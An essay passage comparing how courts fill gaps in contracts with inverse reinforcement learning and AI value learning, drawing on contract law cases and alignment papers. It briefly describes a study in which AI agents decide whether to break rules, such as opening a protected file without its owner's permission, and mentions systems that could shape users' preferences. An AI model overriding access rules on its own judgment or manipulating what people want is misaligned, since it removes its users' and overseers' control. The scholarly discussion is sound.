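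The judge didn't need to decide whether the parties would have required the company to help or allowed it to stay neutral, because either arrangement would have ruled out secret sabotage. The robot that avoided lava in the inverse reward design experiments chose its routes in a similar way. The method works only when the plausible answers have something in common. Weinstein and colleagues note that the ruling leaves open whether the company could have opposed the extension openly, or for a good business reason such as poor service by the vendor.

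## What do courts do besides inferring what the parties wanted?

Vice Chancellor Laster decided the sabotage claim by imagining what the vendor and the company would have said to each other. But judges often fill gaps with a default rule, which is a law that holds unless the parties agree otherwise, or with a duty that comes with every contract of that type. In those cases, they don't ask what the particular parties would have said.

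### Rules for typical parties

A majoritarian default is a default rule that matches what most parties to that kind of contract would want. Suppose the mill fails to deliver and the contract doesn't mention compensation. Courts usually award the bakery the difference between the market price of flour and the contract price. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, point out that a court needs only those two prices to apply this rule, so the rule works in almost any trade.

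The best default depends on how many pairs of parties prefer each rule, how much they gain from it, and how much it costs to write a different clause. Suppose that out of every three pairs of mills and bakeries, two would gain £10 each from a rule that the mill pays for detours, and the third would gain £22 from the opposite rule. If nobody can afford to write their own clause, the minority's rule is better because it yields £22 instead of £20. But if a clause costs only £3, the majority's rule is better. The first two pairs gain £20 between them, and the third writes its own clause and gains £19, for a total of £39. Under the minority's rule, the third pair gains £22 and the other two write their own clauses and gain £7 each, for a total of £36.

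Schwartz and Scott use a similar model to argue that the lawyers who draft uniform laws could never learn these numbers for every industry. They think old court-made rules have lasted because the rules don't depend on such details, and because a court can't keep applying a rule that commercial parties reject.

Majoritarian defaults fit fairly easily into the strong thesis that gap-filling is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The taxi study pooled the trips of 25 drivers, and a judge who knows nothing special about a mill and a bakery can hardly do better than assume they are typical. Courts can also see that a default is unpopular when parties write their own clauses to replace it, so they can learn from parties' behaviour over decades.

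This would work if the judge treated the default as a prior and abandoned it when evidence suggested the parties would have wanted something else. But judges normally apply the default unless the parties actually agreed otherwise. If emails show that the mill and the bakery would probably have capped compensation had they discussed it, the mill normally still owes the full difference, because they never agreed to a cap.

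Sometimes even an actual agreement does not replace a default, because the law regulates how parties may opt out. *Regulating Opt-Out* (Ayres 2012) examines these rules. Under American sales law, for instance, a seller who wants to exclude certain warranties in writing must do so conspicuously and in particular words. If the exclusion is in small print, the buyer may get a warranty that neither side expected.

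### Rules that a party would reject

Ayres and Gertner (1989) argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that some defaults should be terms a party would not want, which they called penalty defaults. A party who dislikes the default has to propose something else, and in doing so reveals information.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a flour mill's steam engine broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The mill had no spare and stood idle, so when the carrier delivered the shaft several days late, the owners claimed their lost profits. The court held that they could recover only losses that arise naturally from such a delay, or that both sides would have had in mind when they contracted. As the judges saw the facts, the carrier knew only that it was carrying a broken mill shaft for the millers, and many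 millers would have had a spare.

To see how this rule could lead a party to disclose information, suppose a carrier has two kinds of customer. The chance of a delay is 10%, and the carrier can cut it to 5% by spending £10 on extra care.

| | Ordinary customer | Customer with no spare shaft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the parcel is late | £20 | £300 |
| Average cost without extra care | £2 | £30 |
| Average cost with extra care, including the £10 | £11 | £25 |

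Extra care is worthwhile only for customers with no spare, who make up one in ten. If carriers had to compensate every loss in full, a carrier that couldn't tell its customers apart would expect to pay out £4.80 per parcel and would add that to everyone's price. It would take no extra care, because doing so would save only £2.40 on average. A customer with no spare would get £30 worth of cover for £4.80, and so would have a strong reason not to tell the carrier about the missing spare.

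Now suppose the default limits compensation to the ordinary £20. A customer with no spare who says nothing pays £2 for that cover and bears another £28 of risk herself. If she explains her situation, she can buy full cover and extra care for £25. She is then £5 better off than if she had said nothing, and the carrier knows which parcel needs the extra care.

Lawmakers would need to know a lot to choose such a rule well. With these figures, full compensation would also separate the customers if asking for a £20 limit cost an ordinary customer less than the £2.80 he would otherwise overpay. But then nine customers in ten would have to ask for the limit, whereas the other rule requires only one in ten to speak up. Schwartz and Scott conclude that nobody drafting a general code could find the right penalty default for each kind of transport, let alone for other trades.

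They also describe a solution from the economist Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, that needs no penalty. The carrier promises everyone full compensation and takes a little off the price for customers who state what a delay would cost them. Since the price doesn't rise with the stated loss, nobody has a reason to hide it. (A rival carrier might lure away the ordinary customers with a lower price and a £20 limit, so this may not survive much competition.)

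The law professor Eric Posner went further in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006). The rule in *Hadley* can be read as majoritarian, since nine of the ten customers above are content with it. Ayres replied that penalty defaults are common, and cited a Wisconsin law that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so that lenders who want to charge more have to say so. Schwartz and Scott object that a party reveals something by departing from any default, so almost every default would count as a penalty default on this definition.

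A second example from Ayres and Gertner is harder to explain as inferring what the parties wanted. American sales law will supply a reasonable price if the parties left it out, but it generally won't enforce a sale with no stated quantity. In effect the default quantity is zero, which no buyer and seller would choose. Ayres and Gertner explain that the parties can write down a number at far lower cost than a court can work one out later. For larger sales, the written record normally has to show a quantity, and the buyer can't enforce more than it shows, even if witnesses remember the real figure. The rule can therefore limit parties who did agree on a quantity, so it doesn't just reflect the fact that people who haven't settled one probably haven't finished making a deal.

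With the figures above, the mill and the carrier in *Hadley*, fully informed, would have agreed on full cover for £25. A court that denies the mill this cover to make the next customer speak up is designing incentives, not estimating what those two parties wanted. A defender of the strong thesis can argue that carriers and their customers, as a group, would welcome a rule that brings out useful information. That may well be true, and penalty defaults would then serve people's wishes in the long run, but the ruling would still not be an estimate of what that mill and that carrier wanted. Under the strong thesis, a court that knowingly rules this way has made a mistake.

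### Duties attached to a type of contract

Some implied terms don't depend on the particular parties. In *Liverpool City Council v Irwin* (1976), tenants in a council tower block had stopped paying rent because the lifts kept failing and the stairs were often dark. Vandals had done much of the damage. The tenancy document listed the tenants' duties but none of the council's. The House of Lords held that a landlord of such a building must take reasonable care to keep the stairs, lifts and rubbish chutes in repair. The tenants still lost on this point, because the council had taken reasonable care.

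The officious bystander test would have failed because the council had written down only the other side's duties. Lord Wilberforce instead asked what the nature of the contract required. This is a term implied in law, and judges have become fairly open about how they choose such terms. In a 2004 case, *Crossley v Faithful & Gould*, an employee who had lost insurance benefits by resigning asked the court to recognise a general duty on employers to look after their employees' finances. Lord Justice Dyson thought necessity was an elusive concept here and preferred to consider reasonableness, fairness and competing policies. The court refused, partly because the duty would have placed a heavy burden on employers.

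*Irwin* can plausibly be redescribed as a search for joint surplus, but this account doesn't extend to duties that the parties can't remove. A flat on the ninth floor is worth little without stairs, so tenants and landlords who bargained freely would probably agree that somebody should maintain them, and the landlord can do it most cheaply. But under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a shop that sells a kettle to a consumer can't exclude the duty to supply one of satisfactory quality, even if the shop and a well-informed customer would both prefer a cheaper kettle without that protection.

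General standards of good faith and fairness raise the same difficulty. On the usual account, a judge goes through the sources of a contract's content in order: the express terms, the parties' conduct under this contract, their earlier dealings, trade custom, default rules, and finally reasonableness. Each prevails over those after it. Zamir (1997), in *The inverted hierarchy of contract interpretation and supplementation*, argues that the reverse order better describes what courts do. On this view, reasonableness, good faith, default rules and trade custom come first and affect how judges read everything else, including the express terms.

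Zamir's judges might simply have a strong prior. Most people who sign a contract expect normal, decent terms, so odd wording is more likely to be a drafting slip than a real wish for an odd deal. Zamir supports this reading when he says that the inverted order can help courts carry out the parties' actual intentions. But he also defends the inverted order on grounds of fair exchange, redistribution and paternalism, which would count even against perfectly clear intentions.

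A standard that courts apply is a prior about what the parties wanted only if enough evidence could overcome it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, parties may set their own measure of good faith as long as it isn't manifestly unreasonable, but they can't disclaim the duty altogether. To that extent good faith isn't a prior, because the duty would remain however strong the evidence that both parties wanted to be free of it.

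Such standards may matter less between firms than they seem to. Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that pursuing fairness in contracts between firms is usually futile, because firms will contract out of any fair rule that reduces their joint surplus when they can. If so, the terms that survive in commercial contracts will mostly be ones the parties want. That supports the strong thesis for these contracts, but only for rules the parties are allowed to change.

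### Text, context and market norms

IRL normally improves with more behaviour to observe. Schwartz and Scott (2010), in *Contract Interpretation Redux*, argue that commercial firms usually want courts to consider less evidence. In the flour case, a judge following their approach would read the whole contract and hear what each side did or failed to do in the dispute. By default, the judge would exclude the negotiations, the earlier contracts, the year of deliveries and the customs of the trade, which make up most of the evidence an IRL program would use.

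The argument is partly about cost. Suppose the mill has a hundred contracts, and a short hearing on the text gets the sum at stake wrong by £500, about as often in the mill's favour as against it. If the mill cares only about averages, these errors cancel out, and paying an extra £2,000 for a longer trial to avoid one would waste money. Schwartz and Scott accept that courts with more evidence are more likely to be accurate, but deny that the extra accuracy is always worth paying for.

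Courts also worry about opportunism. Suppose a contract requires a buyer to take "a minimum of 2000 units". Demand falls, and the buyer claims that everyone in the industry understands "minimum" as an estimate. If courts read words in their ordinary sense, firms that intend a special meaning have to define it in advance, and a disappointed buyer can't invent a trade meaning later.

A 2009 survey that Schwartz and Scott cite found that 38 American states mostly follow this textual approach, while nine admit more context. This is only moderate support, since the survey counts what judges do, and firms may accept a method they would not have chosen. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2014), in *Text and Context*, think the right mix of text and context depends on the market. Firms with good lawyers and stable conditions can write what they mean and ask courts to stick to it. Traders who know their business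 but don't pay lawyers for every deal rely more on courts to understand their practices. When conditions are very uncertain, firms that work together often create their own procedures for exchanging information and settling what a vague contract requires.

A court that ignores the year of deliveries may still be doing what the parties wanted, because they may have wanted it to consider less evidence. Schwartz and Scott acknowledge that parties can share an intention about how a court should discover their other intentions. Bayern builds on a similar idea in *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, arguing that a court should first find out how the parties wanted it to interpret their contract, and that it needs context to do so, even if they wanted it to ignore context from then on.

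This reply shows that textualist courts can serve the parties' preferences, but these courts do so by obeying an instruction to stop looking for those preferences. The strong thesis implies that whoever estimates preferences best will fill gaps best. Yet the firms Schwartz and Scott describe would turn down a better estimator if it needed to read all their correspondence. Cheap and accurate prediction would weaken Schwartz and Scott's argument about cost, though a firm might still worry that its opponent would plant evidence in the correspondence to help its own case.

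Some contracts do call for something close to IRL. A franchise agreement may list many specific duties and then require the franchisee to use "best efforts". Schwartz and Scott explain that a court can infer the parties' goals from the listed duties and use those goals to judge conduct the list doesn't cover. They contrast this with the free-standing duties to act "reasonably" in general codes, which give a judge no evidence of what the parties were trying to achieve. They say commercial parties tend to contract out of these duties.

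Bagchi (2019), in *Risk-Averse Contract Interpretation*, wants courts to read ambiguous terms in light of the parties' background duties, rather than choose between the text and the parties' private context. In commerce, those duties mostly come from the norms of the market. If mills pay for detours under the district's published trade guidance, a judge should assume that this mill pays too, unless the contract clearly departs from the usual arrangement. Bagchi thinks judges can discover market norms more easily and reliably than they can reconstruct a particular bargain, just as they are better at supplying a missing price than a missing quantity.

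Bagchi thinks market norms matter both as evidence of what the parties intended and as a guide to what a reasonable contract would have contained. Only the first use is preference estimation. She regards contract as partly a regulatory tool of the state, so she doesn't think courts have to choose the method of interpretation that the parties would prefer. She would also have judges consider outsiders when they interpret standard forms. Suppose hundreds of mills use a form with an ambiguous clause about detours, and on one reading their lorries would pass through a village at night. A judge following Bagchi would have a reason to prefer the other reading, even if every mill and bakery in the county would have chosen the night route. A value learner could include the villagers' wishes too, but then it would no longer be inferring what the parties wanted.

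### How rulings change later contracts

Contract drafters read court decisions and write later contracts differently because of them. A taxi driver in Pittsburgh, by contrast, had no reason to change her route because of what a research program inferred about her. After the UK Supreme Court's ruling on Marks and Spencer's rent, a careful solicitor acting for a tenant would ask for a refund clause. After the Johnson & Johnson ruling, a careful seller would want "or any alternative" after the name of an approval procedure. Drafters also leave things out because of the courts. Shavell argues that parties can write simpler contracts because they can count on a judge to improve them.

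Courts help produce the behaviour from which later courts infer what parties want. Suppose there are 100 pairs of mills and bakeries. Sixty pairs would prefer that the mill pay for detours and 40 that the bakery pay, but only a quarter of each group care enough to write a clause.

| The court's ruling | Pairs who write their own clause | Pairs who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The mill pays | 10 of the 40 who disagree | 90 |
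| The bakery pays | 15 of the 60 who disagree | 85 |

A later judge who takes silence as approval will conclude that the great majority of parties approve of the existing rule, whatever it is. Silence in real contracts is even harder to interpret, because asking for a change can hurt the party who asks. Schwartz and Scott note that a buyer who requests an extensive warranty may give the seller the impression that she is careless with her purchases. She may keep a default she dislikes to avoid giving that impression.

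An observer can correct for some of this. A judge who knows that only a quarter of the pairs who disagree write a clause can correctly infer from ten clauses that 40 pairs disagree. The method of Jeon and colleagues can account for silence taking less effort than writing a clause. Cooperative IRL also covers people who adapt to their observer, but only when they and the observer share a goal.

So feedback doesn't in principle prevent inference, though it makes the data harder to interpret. But the judge in the first flour case also has to make a rule, which will determine which pairs have to pay for clauses to get what they want and which get it for free. Even a perfect estimate of what one mill and one bakery wanted wouldn't show which rule is best for the other 99 pairs, and under a system of precedent, a judge can't always decide the case without affecting them.

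### Would a correct prediction justify binding someone?

Suppose a judge knows for certain that the mill would have agreed to take the detour at its own expense. The mill never did agree, so it may still ask why the prediction should bind it.

Ronald Dworkin made the classic version of this objection in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if asked. He learns its value on Tuesday. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even if everyone is sure he would have accepted that price on Monday.

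The mill is in a weaker position than the owner of the painting, because it signed a contract and the dispute is about what that contract requires. The owner can also keep his painting without harming anyone, whereas either the mill or the bakery has to bear the cost of the closed bridge. So a court can't avoid imposing something on a party who didn't expressly accept it. Dworkin's objection still shows that the prediction can't be the whole justification, so the judge needs a further reason to follow it, such as fairness to the bakery or the value of making contracts work. English law seems consistent with this, because probable agreement alone isn't enough for an implied term.

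Randy Barnett's *The Sound of Silence* (1992) argues that default rules can be grounded in real consent again. If the parties know the default rule, can easily change it, and say nothing, their silence can show that they accept it. Marks and Spencer and its landlords had expert solicitors, which is a good reason to hold them to the old rule about rent paid in advance. But many people don't know the law, and sensibly don't spend money to learn it. For them, Barnett favours defaults that match common expectations, so that an ordinary person who says nothing usually gets what she expected. A better-informed party who wants something else then has to bring it up.

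Barnett's argument works well for settled rules but poorly for a gap that no rule yet covers, because nobody can consent by silence to a term that a judge devises years later. At most, the parties consented to having a judge fill the gap. When parties do consent by silence, they consent to the rule itself. The rule binds a tenant who would have bargained for a refund as firmly as one who wouldn't, so the court doesn't need to estimate what either would have done.

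Defenders of the strong thesis may fairly reply that all this concerns the authority for a ruling, whereas their claim is about how a court works out its content. A machine that learns its owner's wishes also needs permission to act on them. Dworkin's objection alone therefore doesn't refute the thesis. But in law the two issues are hard to separate, because the reason for binding someone affects which facts are relevant. If the mill is bound because it consented, the judge should ask what it knew about the law when it signed. If it is bound to protect the bakery's reasonable reliance, the judge should ask what the mill led the bakery to expect. Both questions differ from asking what the parties would have agreed to.

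### Hearing both sides and giving reasons

A judge must also let each side answer the other's case. If the judge finds a trade survey overnight and uses it to decide that mills pay for detours, without letting the mill comment on it, the mill has good grounds for appeal even if the survey is accurate.

English judges must also explain their decisions. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat sued over a valuation that they said had missed structural problems. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether the problems existed, and the trial judge preferred the defendant's experts without saying why. The Court of Appeal held that this lack of reasons was enough to order a new trial, whether or not the judge had believed the right experts.

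These duties make rulings more accurate, but that isn't their only purpose. Each side knows facts that the other would rather not mention, and having to write down reasons exposes weak ones. In *Flannery*, the Court of Appeal gave accuracy as one justification for the duty to give reasons, observing that it concentrates a judge's mind. If accuracy were all that mattered, a program with a better record than any judge could skip both duties. But the court also said that fairness requires the parties, especially the loser, to know why they won or lost. The loser needs the reasons to decide whether to appeal. A prediction that the mill should pay, even one that is right 98% of the time, gives the mill nothing to challenge. An inferred reward function would be a little better, because the mill could dispute the claim that the bakery had paid to avoid the risks of the road.

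The judge's authority doesn't depend on getting each case right either. A mistaken ruling about the £40 binds the mill and the bakery unless a higher court overturns it. A retired miller couldn't make either of them pay, even if he guessed exactly what they would have agreed to. They could give him that power by naming him as arbitrator in the contract, but it would then come from their agreement rather than from the accuracy of his guesses.

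## Could value learning be widened until it covers what courts do?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, and there was no vase in the room when she signed it. When one later appears in her path, she walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

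Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the terms that law and custom add to the worker's contract. If she breaks the vase, her employer may make her pay for it or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. She needs to know how other people would judge someone who broke the vase, but she doesn't need to know how much her employer likes it.

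The example suggests a way to defend the strong thesis. Default rules, fixed duties and standards of fairness all count against the view that courts only estimate what the parties wanted. But a value learner could also infer a community's norms, or what everyone affected would accept as fair, so a court that weighs those things might still be a value learner.

### Learning norms instead of preferences

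In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the robot would need the worker's ability to predict what this community would condemn in these circumstances. They don't suggest giving it a list of norms, because the right answer depends too much on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. If the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods, they will care a great deal. When the worker can't predict the community's reaction, she can ask a lawyer or go to court.

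Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "a distinct research program" from teaching machines people's preferences. A preference is one person's ranking of two options, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves. A norm emerges from how people respond to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it can't be reduced to separate preferences. Suppose every miller would like bakeries to pay for detours, but each miller pays because the others would think less of any miller who didn't. Someone who surveyed the millers' wishes would probably conclude that bakeries should pay, although the norm is that mills do.

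An observer watching the millers could also wrongly conclude that they like paying. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people often choose by predicting how their community will react. In such cases, the norm explains the preference rather than the reverse.

Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment* summarises a talk in which Hadfield applied a similar idea to case law. Lawyers all study the same cases, and she thinks the precedents themselves matter less than what lawyers learn from them about how other lawyers will view a decision.

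The defender of the strong thesis can cite a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in which a machine that has learned a norm gives a negative weight to actions the community would judge wrongful, much as guilt discourages people. The norm then becomes part of the reward function, and the program can weigh it against the value of moving the boxes.

The worker predicts whether others would blame her for breaking the vase, while a court may have to decide whether she must pay for it. A trial judge can do part of this job by predicting what an appeal court would hold, but the judges of the highest court would only be predicting their own decision.

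### Imagining an agreement

Instead of norms, the learner could estimate what the people affected would agree to. Philosophers call a moral theory contractualist if it bases right and wrong on such agreements. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people reason this way when they judge whether someone may break a rule.

In their first experiment, a rich stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the front door blue or demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants considered ten kinds of damage and a single offer. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, but in one version the stranger instead threatened the life of Hank's son. Another 100 people stated how much money they would want to let someone do these things to their own property.

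Participants were more likely to approve when the stranger offered more, and less likely when owners would want more compensation, as one would expect if they imagined Hank and the neighbour making a deal. They also said how much of the money Hank should pass on. Many chose half, and when the offer was large, the other answers tended to rise with the compensation that owners wanted. However, about 60% of participants rejected every deal they saw.

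People who cared about total welfare and about the neighbour's losses might also answer like this without imagining a deal. The second experiment, with 163 participants, tested this explanation. In it, the stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, someone picked from the phone book whom Hank can't contact in time. Hank has also just read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake.

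| The most acceptable thing for Hank to do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and give some of the money to Steve | 42.3% |
| Refuse | 41.7% |
| Accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | 10.4% |
| Accept and keep all the money | 3.7% |
| Accept and give the money to charity | 1.8% |
| Accept and give some to Carol | 0% |

People who wanted to do the most good overall would have chosen charity, and people who simply felt for anyone with a freshly painted house would have treated Steve and Carol alike, but very few people did either.

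Levine and colleagues then described Hank's neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or as unreasonable and likely to refuse even if he would gain. The result was inconclusive with 145 participants, but in a repeat with 582, people were clearly more willing to let Hank paint the house and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. They seem to have imagined bargaining with this particular man, whereas an English judge would imagine a reasonable person instead.

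These experiments are good evidence that some people use imagined agreements to judge exceptions to a rule, but they are much weaker evidence about courts. The stories were deliberately outlandish, the participants were members of the public, and the question was whether Hank could break a rule about property, not what an incomplete contract required. A large share of participants simply followed the rule, though Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may also have imagined a negotiation but expected the neighbour to be outraged.

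The answers about Steve and Carol also show that a learner would need to know more than preferences. Both ended up with a house in a colour they hadn't chosen, so a learner that knew only how much each of them minded would treat them alike. The participants treated them differently, presumably because Hank needed Steve's permission but not Carol's. The imagined bargain starts from Steve's right to refuse, which comes from property rules. Similarly, a judge who imagines the mill and the bakery bargaining over the detour must first know whether the mill already owes the bakery a delivery.

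### Approximating a fair agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that AI systems should aim for the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Nobody can work that out for every decision, so they propose that a system choose among less demanding approximations. It could ask the people affected to negotiate, it could simulate their negotiation, or it could reuse the result of an earlier one. For the closed bridge, this might mean getting the mill and the bakery to telephone each other, simulating the call, or applying the district's trade guidance.

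One version of the proposal measures an agreement by the product that Nash used, and selects the method with the highest expected score:

score = product of everyone's gains − cost of the method

In the flour case, the product of the two gains was 800 if the bakery paid £60 for the detour and reached its maximum of 900 if it paid £70. Suppose a simple rule sets the payment at £60, while a simulated negotiation finds £70. If we subtract 60 points for running the simulation and nothing for applying the rule, the simulation still scores higher, 840 to 800.

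Suppose the system measures the bakery's gains in units of £2. The products fall to 400 for the rule and 450 for the simulation. After its cost, the simulation scores only 390, so the system chooses the rule. The choice of method therefore depends on the units, although Nash's solution doesn't. To make that choice, the system has to know the size of each person's gains on a meaningful scale, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often can't determine this. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

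They also tried the idea on language models, using 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face. One was whether to open a protected file when the agent can't contact the colleague who owns it. In half of them, the usual rule and a simulated negotiation lead to the same answer, while in the other half the agent has to break the rule to benefit the people involved.

When prompted to follow rules, the models produced little text and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly always right but produced the most text. A third prompt, which asked them to pick a method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, gave results in between and helped the smallest model most. However, Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, based on what a simulated negotiation would produce, so the scores show that models can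 carry out the method but not that it gives the right answers.

Levine and colleagues apply the same reasoning to law. Suppose a town bans loud noise after 10 pm, but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party, while a system with that information could allow an exception. In their view, laws are often simple approximations of a better agreement that would take too much effort to find.

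The Johnson & Johnson case could be an example. The Delaware Supreme Court held the parties to the approval procedure they had named, even though the change of procedure was immaterial. A contractualist could see this as a rule that saves effort but gave a poor result in an unusual case. Another contractualist could argue that firms would agree in advance to a strict rule because it makes rulings predictable. Both answers are consistent with the theory until somebody measures the costs.

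### From preferences to standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that serves one person. People usually form their preferences from reasons and values, so a machine that has learned only their preferences will have difficulty predicting what they would endorse in a new situation. Some options may also have no ranking, as when someone must choose between a free country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom.

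A standard reward function also can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because it scores each situation and action separately. The description of the situation would have to include what the person promised earlier. Designers can add that information, but they have to know that it matters, as it obviously does for contracts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. For example, a good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants, leaves hard personal choices to them, and refuses to help them hurt others. They argue that developers already do something like this. People who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy, so their choices are evidence about a standard.

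This helps the defender, because a training method that can learn "helpful" could perhaps also learn "reasonable for a mill", and courts routinely apply standards of that kind. But the reward model would then represent a standard of conduct, and a mill and a bakery could both have wanted something that falls short of that standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that any task an intelligent agent can do can be framed as maximising reward. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A dispute over £40 for a detour may well be narrow enough for reward learning. Their criticism is stronger where a court must weigh money against something like a tenant's safety.

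*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with a system. If so, a system can satisfy more preferences by changing what people want, and measuring satisfaction won't show whether the system respected people's preferences or shaped them. Courts face a milder version of this problem, since people come to expect the terms that courts usually supply.

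### Rules, reasoning and institutions

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to design AI systems around law. It describes three things developers could borrow from law, some of which a learned reward could represent more easily than others.

| What developers could borrow | Example | What a learned reward could hold |
|---|---|---|
| The content of legal rules | A program that builds a website respects copyright | Most of it, if someone keeps it up to date |
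| Methods of legal reasoning | A chatbot works out what "respect privacy" requires | Ratings of good and bad arguments |
| Legal institutions and relationships | A financial assistant acts only within the authority its user gave it | The desired behaviour, but not the user's powers |

Content is the easiest of these to put into a reward function, because a designer can penalise breaches of copyright just as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would penalise breaking the vase. But law changes over time and differs between countries. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage in legislatures and courts continually updating the target. A reward function learned from last year's cases would not reflect these updates, so it would need an instruction to look up current law. The program would then defer to a legislature, regardless of what it had inferred about people's values.

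Kolt and colleagues also treat legal compliance as a minimum. Law leaves many moral questions open, some laws are unjust, and perfect obedience can do harm. Most people, for example, would not want a self-driving car to obey the speed limit even in a medical emergency.

In their example of legal reasoning, a user asks an AI system to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The system's instructions tell it to "respect privacy" but don't mention this situation. Like a judge, it could compare earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose. Developers could reward such reasoning by having lawyers rate examples of it. However, lawyers disagree about method, so someone has to decide whose ratings count. A lawyer who reads rules literally, for example, may give low marks to an argument from purpose.

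A good method also has to produce reasons that others can examine. At the Foresight Institute talk, Hadfield distinguished explaining a decision from justifying it. People ask a judge for reasons that fit the way their community makes decisions, not for a causal account of what happened in her brain, and they check whether those reasons are consistent. A complete record of how a reward model reached its score would explain why the mill has to pay, but it might not contain any reason the mill ought to accept.

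Kolt and colleagues look for institutions in agency law, which governs people who act for others. An AI assistant that handles someone's money could follow the same principles by staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when its instructions are unclear. Rewards can encourage this behaviour, but they can't give the user the power to dismiss the assistant or to have someone independent review what it did. Courts depend on similar arrangements, such as appeal courts, which somebody would still have to set up even if a program could learn to obey them.

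### When any consideration counts as a reward

The defender can always widen the reward function again by adding values, such as predictable rulings, respect for precedent and letting both sides speak. If there is no limit on what the defender may add, value learning will eventually cover everything that courts do.

A definition of value learning wide enough to cover what courts do would also cover everything else. Suppose a judge decides every case by tossing a coin. We can describe her as maximising a reward that equals one when she follows the coin and zero when she doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising some function. If the coin-tosser counts as a value learner, we learn nothing about courts by calling them value learners.

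An unlimited version of the thesis also makes it hard to see how a court could be wrong. A learner can be wrong about its target. For example, the observer in the first IRL example could conclude that the mill's manager was punctual when she wasn't. But if the reward function is defined as whatever considerations moved the judge, every ruling is correct, and appeal judges would have no mistaken rulings to overturn.

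This objection doesn't apply to every widening. The claim that courts learn community norms could be false, and so could the claim that they estimate fair agreements. But each can imply a different ruling from the original claim in the same case. In the district where mills pay for detours, the norm puts the cost on the mill even if this mill and this bakery would have agreed otherwise. If a defender may switch between the two claims after seeing each ruling, no ruling can prove the defender wrong.

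To make the thesis testable, its defenders would have to specify, before looking at the rulings, whose values the court is learning, what evidence it learns from, and which features the reward function may depend on. The first two predictions below apply to a version about the parties' own preferences, the third to any version that includes a reward function, and the last to a version about community norms.

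| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what the parties wanted changes the ruling | Show some judges reliable emails suggesting that both sides would have capped compensation | Judges apply the usual default whether or not they have seen the emails |
| Facts that don't bear on those wishes make no difference | Tell every judge that neither side thought of the risk, and vary how foreseeable it was | Judges fill the gap only when the risk was hard to foresee |
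| Inferred values carry over to new kinds of gap | Fit a reward function to rulings on delivery costs, then predict rulings on spoiled flour | A program that copies the most similar precedent predicts just as well |
| Rulings follow current norms | Find trades where opinion has moved away from an old precedent | Judges keep following the precedent |

Researchers could run the first two tests with mock cases. The experiment with Steve and Carol is a good model because it used a situation where the rival explanations predicted different answers. The Johnson & Johnson ruling suggests that Delaware judges would fail the foreseeability test, at least if they applied the law as their Supreme Court stated it.

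The defender could reply that those judges value predictability as well as the parties' wishes. Adding predictability is reasonable if the defender does so in advance and estimates its weight from other cases. That weight would then have to predict when Delaware judges refuse to fill a gap and when they are willing to, as in the dispute about sabotaged contract extensions.
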